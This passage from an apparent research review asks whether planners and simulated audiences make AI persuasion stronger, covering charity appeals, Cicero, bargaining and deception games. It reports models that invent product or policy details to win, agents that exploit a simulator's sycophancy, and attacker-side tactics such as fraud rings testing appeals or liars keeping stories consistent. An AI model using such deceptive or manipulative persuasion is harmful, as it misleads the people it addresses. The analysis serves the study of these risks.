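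Errors can also go in the other direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers overstated a chatbot's success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on hard ones. Success varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English. This is a particular concern for manipulation tests because Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded differently from people in the UK and the US.

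An agreeable simulated target probably makes a test overstate what a plain model can do, but it doesn't necessarily make the test err on the side of caution. If nearly every simulated donor gives in to the plain model, a planner has almost no room to do better, and the test would understate what search adds.

Sounding human isn't enough to make a simulator a good stand-in for a person either. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), three annotators read 50 pairs of conversations from research on emotional support and charity appeals. Each pair had one conversation with a real person and one with a simulator. The annotators labelled 48% human and 32% simulated, and couldn't decide on 20%. A simulated donor could pass as human in this test and still agree to give far too easily.

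### How search exploits a simulator's mistakes

A draft can get the top score because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. The more drafts the search tries, the more likely it is to find one that the simulator badly overrates. Suppose a simulated donor gives the highest scores to drafts that mention an independent audit, and 2% of drafts mention one. The chance that at least one draft does, and that the planner therefore sends an audit message, is 22% with 12 drafts and 87% with 100, whether or not real donors care about audits. Extra drafts can therefore make the result worse, whereas under the selection formula they always help a little.

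The same effect occurs on a larger scale in training. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents trained to serve a simulated user. When the simulator answered in nearly the same way each time, the agent's training score stayed high while its real competence fell, because it had learned the simulator's habits. A simulator with more varied answers reduced the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) identifies sycophancy as another exploitable fault, because an agent can earn approval from a simulated user who agrees with its errors.

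A planner could rehearse against several personas or have a second model check the winning draft. These steps help only if the personas, or the two models, make different mistakes. Pohl and colleagues' personas mostly preferred the same kinds of arguments, so rehearsing with twenty of them may be close to rehearsing with one donor twenty times. Chen and colleagues found that language models agree with one another considerably more than they agree with people, so the second model may well approve a bad draft that the first one chose.

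Lookahead can also compound errors, because each simulated reply becomes part of the conversation that produces the next one. If a simulated donor gave the right kind of answer 80% of the time, independently at each turn, a three-turn rollout would be right throughout 51% of the time and a five-turn rollout 33%. Running more rollouts averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct for a simulated donor who is slightly too willing at every turn, because those errors all go in the same direction. Pohl and colleagues call the general risk "simulation drift". They inferred it from how badly the models did without real starting opinions, and did not measure it over several rounds.

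Planning again after each real reply limits the effect of the simulator's errors, but it can't undo a message already sent. Looking further ahead therefore helps only while seeing later turns improves the ranking of drafts more than the accumulated errors worsen it. With a poor simulator, it may be best to simulate only one reply ahead.

Simulators can be improved, but better chatbots won't necessarily be better simulators. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were among the weakest at imitating customers' behaviour, probably because developers had trained them to be helpful and agreeable. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter simulator that learned from human conversations. Agents trained with it did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5. Making the simulated user less forthcoming can also help. In *Not Every User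 Says It All* (2026), agents trained with fully informative users lost about 11 points of task success when users left things out. Agents trained on incomplete answers, using the paper's proposed method, still did well with forthcoming users.

All of those comparisons used simulated users. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) argues that the ultimate test of a simulator is whether agents trained on it do better with real people, a test that is hard to run when tasks follow a detailed script.

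### The Stanford simulated-audience study

One such test with people had an encouraging result for simulation, even though the simulator was surprisingly crude. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, the characters voted between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second version, called "text feedback", the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

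The table gives the results for text feedback. The first column of figures shows how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. In sales, another language model flagged pitches that might count as unfair or deceptive marketing. In the other two tasks, the figures are for messages containing numbers that weren't in the source.

| Task and model | Share of wins above 50% | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
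|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. After training, one model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A simulated shopper sees only the pitch, so an invented detail can win the sale without penalty. A planner that scored drafts with the same audience would have the same incentive, so a test of a search-augmented system should check whether the messages are accurate as well as how well they persuade.

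The changes are small in absolute terms. In sales, each model produced between three and four more flagged pitches per 1,024 products. The study's abstract quotes relative increases, which look larger, and it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing although the two figures come from different training methods. When the researchers described the audience by age, income and education instead, the models still won more often and the sales pitches still became more misleading, but the average rise in invented election figures disappeared.

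The test with people covered only Llama's sales pitches. Participants saw 49 pairs of product descriptions and, without spending any money, picked the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices. That is 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% it received from the simulated audience. The close match is partly luck, since the margin of error is at least three points either way. Each of the 38 participants made about 25 choices, which El and Zou treated as independent, so the reported p-value somewhat overstates the strength of their evidence.

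Even so, a model did learn something about what real shoppers like from a simulated audience of film characters. This is consistent with the near-zero correlations of Pohl and colleagues, because training on about a thousand products rewards whatever appeals to most readers most of the time, and people and language models share some of those broad preferences. Predicting which of three comments will convince one particular person is much harder, and closer to what a planner does in conversation. Nobody checked whether the campaign statements won over real voters. El and Zou point out that real people know things from outside the message and may punish a claim they recognise as false.

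### Learning from real replies

An attacker with enough real conversations doesn't need an accurate simulator. A fraud ring that sends thousands of fake charity appeals sees who answers and who pays, and it can train a reward model on those outcomes, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their own participants' conversations. Training on real outcomes can directly raise ρ in the selection formula. The data also cover people who walked away, whom simulations misjudge most.

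The ring may not even need a reward model. Suppose one appeal brings in money from 2% of recipients and another from 3%. Sending each version to about 3,800 people would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A mass mailing can reach that many people in a day. Ordinary businesses collect such data too. The matchmaking service that Chen studied had a transcript of every sales conversation and a record of who paid.

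This reply works best for attacks that are easy to repeat and produce quick results. Someone trying to manipulate one particular official gets a single attempt and has no record of how that person responded to earlier drafts. Changes in political belief are also hard to observe from outside, and each failed message may alert the target or lead to a complaint. In those cases the attacker must again rely on a simulated target or on general knowledge of people. Data from other targets can supply some of that knowledge, but predictions based on it will be poor if the new target is unusual.

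## Do reasoning models already plan conversations without an external planner?

An attacker who needs general knowledge of people can get much of it from the language model itself. In GDP-Zero, ChatGPT wrote the appeals and simulated the donor's replies, so the planner had no information about donors that ChatGPT lacked. If a planner adds no knowledge, a reasoning model might get the same benefit without one.

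### The case that a planner is redundant

Developers train reasoning models largely by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the results, and training makes the behavior that led to good scores more likely. If the task is a conversation and the score depends on how it ended, training reinforces messages based on what happened several turns later. For example, an opening question that raises no money by itself becomes more common if conversations that start with it tend to end in a donation.

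Tree search estimates the value of such a question during the conversation by simulating answers. Training does similar work beforehand, over thousands of conversations, so the finished model asks the question without a search. The model can also write out, in its private reasoning, how the donor might answer each draft. An external planner would then make hundreds of extra calls and usually pick the message the model would have sent without it.

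The argument holds even if the model makes mistakes, as long as the planner shares them, which is plausible when the same model plays the donor. But a planner could still correct one kind of mistake, where the model has all the information it needs but misses an option that a systematic comparison would find.

A fair test would have two versions of the same model talk to people, each with the same computing budget. One would use the budget for a planner and the other for longer reasoning before each message. Equal results would mean that the planner is redundant at that budget, but it might still help at a larger one if longer reasoning stops improving results.

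Researchers would need many conversations to establish that the results are equal. If about 40% of people agree, each version needs roughly 740 for a margin of error of five percentage points on the difference. Equal results could also mean that the planner was bad, for instance because its simulated donor gave in too easily. To check, the researchers could add the same planner to a model that doesn't reason first and see whether it helps there.

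### What a small model learned from outcomes

Training on outcomes can teach a model to think ahead in a negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called SocialRL, tested on a small model with 4 billion parameters. A separate copy of the model was trained for each of six tasks, and the only reward was a score from 0 to 1 for the final outcome. For the two price-haggling tasks, the model first imitated examples, because it almost never opened with an offer low enough to learn that low offers work.

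| Task | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained on the task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sharing camping supplies | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Buying or selling second-hand goods | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Agreeing a job contract | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
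| Buying in a marketplace | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

In one example, a buyer hoped to pay $209 for an item listed at $275. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model offered $150, then $165, turned down $250 and settled at $190. Opening at $150 makes sense only if the buyer expects a counteroffer, which is the kind of move lookahead is supposed to find. The trained models also wrote less per turn, even counting their private reasoning, so they don't seem to have achieved this by rehearsing at length.

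Search might have found the same move, but with more computation. Only 3% of the untrained buyer's openings in this task were below its target, compared with 78% after training. If each draft had an independent 3% chance of being a low offer, a planner would need about 50 drafts for a 78% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it as the best.

The model often learned skills specific to the task. The copy trained on the marketplace improved the most there, but on average it was no better than the untrained model at the other five tasks. Training on meeting schedules made the model considerably worse at haggling and job contracts. This weakens the redundancy argument as applied to commercial models. Developers can easily score mathematics and programming solutions, but skill at those tasks may not carry over to a charity appeal. Broad training can help, since a single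 copy that Hua and colleagues trained on all six tasks in a carefully chosen order averaged 0.63.

They also tested whether making the model think explicitly about the other side helps. Before each move, the model had to state what its counterpart wanted, choose an action and predict the reply. Telling the untrained model to do this lowered its average score on four of the tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. It identified the counterpart's preferences correctly about 62% of the time, but predicted the next action correctly only about 54% of the time.

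Training on examples of such reasoning written by GPT-5.2 worked much better. The small model then averaged 0.546, compared with 0.500 after training on GPT-5.2's actions alone. Its predictions of the next action improved by about 30 percentage points. Trained versions that predicted replies more accurately tended to get better deals, whereas accuracy about preferences made little difference.

Rollouts consist of predicted replies, so this correlation suggests that lookahead is useful, whether the model or a planner does it. It also suggests that a planner built on the untrained model would have worked badly, because its simulated counterpart would have made the wrong move almost half the time. Better predictions would improve the planner's rollouts as well as the model's own choices, so such training could make a planner more useful. Hua and colleagues didn't attach a planner to any of the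 models or report games against people, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

### The MindGames experiments

General-purpose reasoning models haven't had this training on particular games, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, did very badly at a task that requires asking questions before giving information. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3 could plan what to say using theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people know and want.

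The game MindGames has three policy proposals, each of which raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things that the target may care about. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows five. At the start, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it learned the other four effects, it would switch to another proposal that the persuader doesn't want. If it learned only a particular two of the four, it would prefer the persuader's proposal, so the persuader loses by telling it everything.

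In the first experiment, the target was a bot that picked the best proposal according to its assigned values and the information it had. The bot answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask the bot about its values and information. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see both from the start.

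When the information was hidden, o3 succeeded 6% of the time and human persuaders 29%. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would win at most about 7.5% of games, so o3 did no better than chance. When the information was revealed, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and human persuaders 22%. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), which introduced the game, reports the same pattern for o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model.

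o3 did ask questions in the hidden condition, 4.7 per game compared with 6.1 for people. The trouble was that it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, about twice as many as people did. In one published game, o3 promoted two benefits of its proposal in its opening message and learned only several messages later that the bot disliked both. It then claimed that a third effect was far larger than the other two, although the game gave no sizes for any of them. A disclosure can't be taken back, so a persuader who looked even a few turns ahead would have asked first.

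Moore and colleagues suspect that o3 relies on associations between situations and arguments, without working out how a person's beliefs and wishes produce a choice. They acknowledge that o3 may instead be weak at planning over several steps, remembering, or keeping track of what it has learned. It may also expect the cooperation that is normal in human conversation, which the bot did not provide. Some failures could also come from GPT-4o, which decided whether each message counted as a question or a disclosure. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 disclosures that a human rater found.

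The set-up may have handicapped o3 too. At each turn, o3 received only the messages exchanged so far, so it apparently had to plan again without access to its earlier reasoning.

### A program that would beat the bot

A very simple addition would solve the bot's game. The example below uses the school-lunch theme from MindGames with invented effects. The target likes saving money, giving students more choice and improving animal welfare, and each improvement is worth one point. The persuader wants menu A. Asterisks mark the four facts that the target doesn't know.

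| Menu | Money | Choice | Animal welfare | Score on known facts | Score on all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* | 0 | 2 |
| C | +1 | 0 | −1* | 1 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C but would prefer B if it knew everything. The program first asks what the target likes and what it knows about the menus. From the answers, it identifies the four facts the target is missing. It can disclose or withhold each one, which gives 16 possible sets of disclosures. For each set, the program adds up the scores as the target would.

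| Facts the program discloses | A | B | C | The bot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A saves money | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its earlier choice in a tie |
| A saves money; C is worse for animals | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Those two, and B offers more choice | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B tie |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Only one of the 16 sets makes A the bot's outright favourite. Two leave A tied with B, seven leave the bot with C, and six move it to B. The program needs no tree search or simulated target, because it already knows the bot's decision rule. If it read the bot's answers correctly, it should win nearly every game of this kind.

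Moore and colleagues didn't build such a program, but the example shows how a test result can understate what the model would do with a few lines of extra software. Even without a program, an instruction to ask both questions before disclosing anything might have closed much of the gap, since o3 won 65% of games when it could see the information.

### Why the bot's game says little about people

Persuaders did not need to beat the bot to persuade people. In a second experiment, people replaced the bot as the target. They were assigned values and earned a bonus for picking the proposal that best fit those values. In a third, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

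| Target | o3, hidden | Human persuader, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuader, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing assigned roles | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3's lead was statistically significant in the revealed condition of both experiments, but not in the hidden condition of either. The samples are small, and the 94% represents 17 of 18 games. The researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice didn't match the target's recorded values, which removed about three-quarters of o3's games in the third experiment. With those games included, o3's lead in the hidden condition of that experiment was also significant.

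o3 succeeded with people while hardly asking them anything. In the hidden condition, it asked 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. The researchers also worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation, given the facts that had come up. In the second experiment's hidden condition, o3's disclosures would have won over the bot in 2% of games, compared with the 51% in which o3 won over the person.

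Moore and colleagues offer several reasons for this difference. People volunteer what they want, so the persuader has less need to ask. When two proposals look equally good, a person may go along with the persuader, but the bot keeps its earlier choice. A persuader can also change what people value, as o3 seemed to attempt when it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. The people playing assigned roles almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the bot's choice, so they weren't simply making mistakes.

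o3 may also have benefited from giving people more information, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the second experiment, its advantage over human persuaders remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of facts and the length of messages, and longer messages were associated with less success.

Some of the information o3 gave was invented. In a published conversation about ocean energy, it told a real person that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, and that the turbines' frames would act as artificial reefs. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, marine health and local income. The person asked several follow-up questions and then chose o3's proposal, whereas the bot would have ignored the invented details.

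The 16-set program would therefore improve something that contributed very little to o3's success with people. The program also depends on withholding facts, which is harder when the target can ask about menu B. The persuader would then have to answer, dodge the question or lie, and an evasive answer might lose the target's trust.

In the revealed condition, the persuader gets the information that a good opponent model would have to infer, so the results roughly indicate how much such a model could add. With this information, o3 gained 59 percentage points against the bot and 15 points with people playing roles, though the 15-point gain could easily be due to chance. With people's own values, the gain was 51 points, but it was based on 41 games and was no longer significant when the researchers included the games they had excluded. Knowing more about the target may well help with people,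 but these experiments are too small to show how much.

### Do newer models need less help?

o3 is old by the standards of the field, and Moore and colleagues tested no later model. The SocialRL comparison suggests that newer models do negotiate better without a planner. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.61, though Hua and colleagues hadn't trained either model on the tasks. In the marketplace, GPT-5.5's score of 0.99 leaves a planner almost nothing to add.

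Other reasoning models have had trouble turning knowledge of an opponent into a better deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, warranty and delivery time, and repeated the experiment with another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

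The models' private reasoning showed that they understood these preferences early. But when only the seller had the summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one. The seller used its knowledge to accommodate the buyer and didn't get enough in return. Final deals also depended much more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued.

This looks like a different weakness from o3's. In MindGames, o3 used the target's preferences well once it could see them, but a single well-chosen message could be enough to succeed there. In the car negotiation, the information helped only if the seller traded one term for another over several turns.

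Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making the models name a concession and a demand before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. A planner that simulated the rest of the negotiation might do better than this template, which covers only a single exchange, but the study didn't include one. Both models tested date from 2025.

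Reasoning models may not look very far ahead in other settings either. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the options that models considered in their written reasoning during a two-player board game, and finds that their planning was short-sighted. Short-sightedness matters less in a conversation, where simulated replies soon become unreliable, than in a board game, where the rules determine what follows from a move.

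The format of the conversation made a surprisingly large difference for two more recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the models answer directly, reason before each answer, or reason in a format that treated each message as a call to a software tool and the other person's reply as the tool's output. The models lost their earlier reasoning at every turn in ordinary reasoning mode, as o3 apparently did in MindGames, but kept it in the tool format.

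The table shows average donations, out of a possible $2, and a bargaining score for buyers. A buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price and 0 if it pays the midpoint between its target and the seller's or fails to reach a deal.

| Model and task | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning in the tool format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, donation | $0.63 | $0.68 | $0.76 |
| DeepSeek, donation | $0.66 | $0.67 | $0.69 |
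| Qwen, bargaining | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek, bargaining | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

Reasoning helped much more in bargaining than in charity appeals. The tool format improved results further in every row, while the models wrote 42% to 81.5% less reasoning per decision than in ordinary reasoning mode. Keeping the earlier reasoning doesn't fully explain this further gain, because Qwen did better in the tool format than in an ordinary conversation that also kept its reasoning.

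The tool format also seems to have made the models ask more useful questions. In three emotional-support scenarios, they drew out new information in 13 of 18 conversations with the format, compared with 2 of 18 in ordinary reasoning mode. Chen, Lin and colleagues picked these scenarios because the format had done well in them, so the general effect is probably smaller.

These results partly support the redundancy argument, because the models had some planning ability that the tool format brought out without search and an ordinary chat didn't. They also count against treating a reasoning model's score in an ordinary chat as its best performance. If a tester found that a planner improved on ordinary reasoning mode, the tool format might have produced the same gain with less computation.

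All the conversation partners in this study were simulated, and more than 90% of the donors gave something in both reasoning conditions, so they may have been easier to persuade than real donors. The study had no condition with an external planner, but one would be straightforward to add. The models wrote so much less reasoning in the tool format that researchers could add rollouts without using more tokens than ordinary reasoning mode. They could then compare that version with one that used the same number of added tokens for longer reasoning.

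## In which social tasks should planning matter most?

Whether rollouts beat longer reasoning probably depends on the conversation. Lookahead helps only if an early message raises or lowers the value of later ones. Suppose a persuader sends seven messages, and each shifts the listener by an amount that doesn't depend on the earlier messages. The total effect is the sum of these shifts, so a persuader who always sends the message with the largest immediate effect can't do better by looking ahead.

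A short chat about one policy comes fairly close to that simple sum. A model that opens with a weak argument can make a stronger one later and lose little. In bargaining, however, the first offer limits all the later ones. A buyer who opens at $209, for example, can't easily go back to $150.

Questions also make later turns depend on earlier ones, and planning when to ask matters most with people who volunteer little information. The MindGames bot, which volunteered no information, is an extreme case. Conversations among several people add more dependencies, because a promise to one person can make a promise to another impossible to keep, and the two may tell each other what they were promised.

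A long deception also has to stay consistent. Five statements form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of containing a noticeable contradiction, a liar would avoid one 90% of the time with five statements but only 15% of the time with twenty. Lookahead could help the liar avoid claims that will be hard to keep up, though a written record of who has heard what might provide much of the same benefit without simulating the target.

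### Do standard tests leave these tasks out?

In Google's studies and the large political trials, each participant discussed one subject in one short sitting and had no reason to check the model's story with someone else. Planning should matter somewhat more in MakeMeSay, because a careless early hint can reveal the codeword.

So standard tests probably sample the tasks in which lookahead and opponent models help least. The same isn't true of best-of-N selection, which helped somewhat in short political chats.

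Whether this is a flaw depends on the threat. The tests closely match the task of someone who wants to shift opinion on one policy through a million short chats, but not that of a fraudster who cultivates one victim for weeks. The argument from task structure is still only a prediction, though, and most of the evidence for it comes from games.

### How Cicero turned plans into messages

The best-known system that joins a language model to a planner is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. In the game, seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding. Players need allies to make progress, but each wants to win alone, so alliances often end in betrayal.

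In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, described how Cicero decides what to say:

1. A model trained on human games predicts each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planner adjusts these predictions to allow for self-interest, then picks Cicero's own best move in response.
3. It also picks a move for the other player. From the moves that player seems likely to make, it takes the one that would help Cicero most.
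4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message to fit this pair of moves, which the researchers call "intents".
5. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intents or would hurt Cicero's position.

Cicero recalculates the intents every time it sends or receives a message. The adjustment for self-interest matters because other players lie. In each round of the calculation, the planner makes the probability of a move a proportional to

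τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability from the model of human play, Q(a) is how good the move would be for the player making it, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the human model. Suppose England has agreed to withdraw, and the human model gives an 80% chance that it will and a 20% chance that it will attack. Withdrawing is worth 0.5 to England and attacking 0.6. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%, so Cicero largely takes England at its word. With λ at 0.1 it is 40%, and with λ at 0.02 it is 97%. (These numbers are invented.)

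The last filter is a small search over messages. For each candidate, Cicero recalculates how everyone would act after reading it, and drops the message if the result is worse for Cicero. In 62% of comparisons, experts preferred the messages that passed this filter to the ones it removed. Giving the language model the intents also helped. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when it received only the board and the conversation.

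Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

These results show that the combined system was strong, but not how much the planner improved the conversation, because no version without a planner played in the league. Cicero planned its moves in depth, but Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it modeled dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not account for how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, and it had little control over when to ask a question or reveal information.

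### Did Cicero win by persuading people?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had played only as well as the people. On average, it also finished with more territory than people did from each of the seven starting positions.

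To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended moves before talking began, and logged Cicero's plans for comparison. For example, they counted England as having persuaded Germany if Germany had planned something else but moved to Sweden after England suggested it. People and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People took up 21.1% of suggestions from other people, but only 10.9% of Cicero's.

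Two features of the study may have made Cicero look less persuasive than it was. The players knew that they were facing bots and became good at spotting them, so they may have ignored good suggestions. Cicero is also designed to suggest moves that the other player is already likely to make, and if a player had already planned a move, making it didn't count as persuasion.

Cicero also broke its word less often than human players did. An automated detector flagged broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of messages between people, though these rates are rough because only about half of the flags were correct. Players still suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected one another. Meta had designed Cicero to be largely honest, so the low rate doesn't show that it couldn't deceive.

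Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play one another in 180 games, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. Copies that sent sensible messages about moves gained only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference well within the margin of error. Copies that started as France gained 2.8 more than those that started as Russia. In these games, planning helped almost entirely through the moves, though conversation may matter more when people are playing.

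A test of a search-augmented system has to measure persuasion separately from success, because a system can do very well in Diplomacy by choosing good moves even if its messages convince few people. In a charity appeal, the system can only send messages, so any gain from planning has to come through them.

### Bargaining with the same opponent again and again

Bargaining is closer to that, since a buyer can influence the seller only through offers and arguments. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the same language model with and without a planner, which the Cicero studies did not do. In one of the games, a seller with a production cost of 43 haggled with a buyer who had a budget of 63, leaving a surplus of 20 to divide. They played repeatedly, and each could remember earlier rounds.

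The planner came up with five strategies and wrote a message for each. A second copy of the model used the opponent's past behaviour to play the opponent in simulations of the rest of the negotiation. The planner then sent the message that led to the best simulated deal.

The table shows each method's gain over the same model answering directly, apparently as a percentage of the surplus. In the "judge" column, a language model picked the best of several messages without simulating anything. In the "imagined" column, the model had to run all the simulations inside a single long answer.

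| Model and role | Reasoning mode | Judge | Imagined | Planner with opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | no such mode | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | no such mode | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

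The planner came first in every row, but its lead is often within the margins of error of about one to three points. With Claude, the planner's gains were small in both roles, and its result as a buyer can't be distinguished from reasoning mode's. The planner's advantage is clear when Qwen was the buyer. When Qwen was the seller, almost all of the gain came from writing several messages and choosing one, and simulating the future added almost nothing. In a second game, where the players traded resources they valued differently, the planner also did best in five of six cases.

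These results count against the idea that reasoning makes a planner redundant, at least for models from 2025. In all six rows, asking a model to imagine all the futures in one answer did worse than running the simulations separately.

The gains depended heavily on the variety of the messages. When Liu and colleagues drew all five messages from the same prompt instead of from five strategies, Qwen's gain as a buyer fell from 10.0 to 1.6, and Llama's gain as a seller fell from 14.7 to −1.3. This fits the selection formula and strengthens the suspicion that the large political trials, which drew every draft from one prompt, underestimated the benefit of selection.

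Repetition helped the planner because its opponent model ranked the messages more accurately as it received more data on the opponent's behaviour. Plain models mostly failed to improve over 20 rounds, even though they had access to the same history.

However, the opponents were all language models, and rollouts helped much less against people in the 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also prove that the planner's possible loss grows in proportion to the sum of the simulator's errors over the opponent's turns. Doubling the number of turns in a negotiation may give the planner more to plan for, but it can also double the loss from a bad simulator.

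Talks among several parties have a further difficulty, because a deal needs support from enough of them. In the six-party negotiation that Konishi and colleagues simulated, only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone, and 21 had enough support to pass. The models had more trouble settling on a workable deal than finding one. When plainly prompted, they proposed one at some point in 97% of runs but ended on one in only 76%. Giving the leading party an opponent model raised the second figure to 78%, and giving one to every party raised it to 89%. A lone persuader would therefore have gained little here from an opponent model, although the rate of unanimous deals rose somewhat more.

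### Finding liars and being one

In hidden-role games, players must work out who is lying. The logic can be simple but easy to miss. Suppose two of five players are secretly Evil and can sabotage missions. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain exactly one Evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, is Good. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) reports that the smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong.

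GRAIL is a system that plays the board game Avalon, in a version with four Good and two Evil players. A program outside the language model estimates the probability that each player is Evil and updates it after every vote and mission. The language model, GPT-4.1, reads the chat, adjusts these probabilities, and writes GRAIL's messages. Against teams of bots, GRAIL won 75% of its games. ReCon, an earlier system that prompts the same model to reason in steps, won 43%.

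In a trial with people, three AI agents and one human teammate played against two human liars. Teams with GRAIL won 10 of 15 games and teams with the reasoning model o4-mini won 4 of 15, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Besides its structure, GRAIL had the advantage that its tracking program had learned from more than 100,000 human games how people behave when they lie.

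GRAIL provides some of the best evidence that an explicit model of other players helps against real people, but it uses that model to catch lies. It never plays the Evil side, and Rahimirad and colleagues say that it often fails to explain its reasoning persuasively. Lying successfully also requires estimating what the other players believe about the liar.

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar tracker to language models playing Werewolf, in which three of nine players are secretly werewolves. The honest side won 41 of 200 games without the tracker's estimates and 78 of 200 with them. But the players' actions matched the estimates only about a fifth of the time. Giving the estimates only to the werewolves also helped the honest side more than giving them only to the honest side did, so the tracker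 seems, if anything, to have made the werewolves worse at winning. Gao and colleagues treat the cause as unresolved.

Repeated play should make planning more valuable to a liar. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) points out that people who often play together learn how each of them behaves on either team. A trick that wins one game can therefore expose the player in the next.

### An agent with several identities

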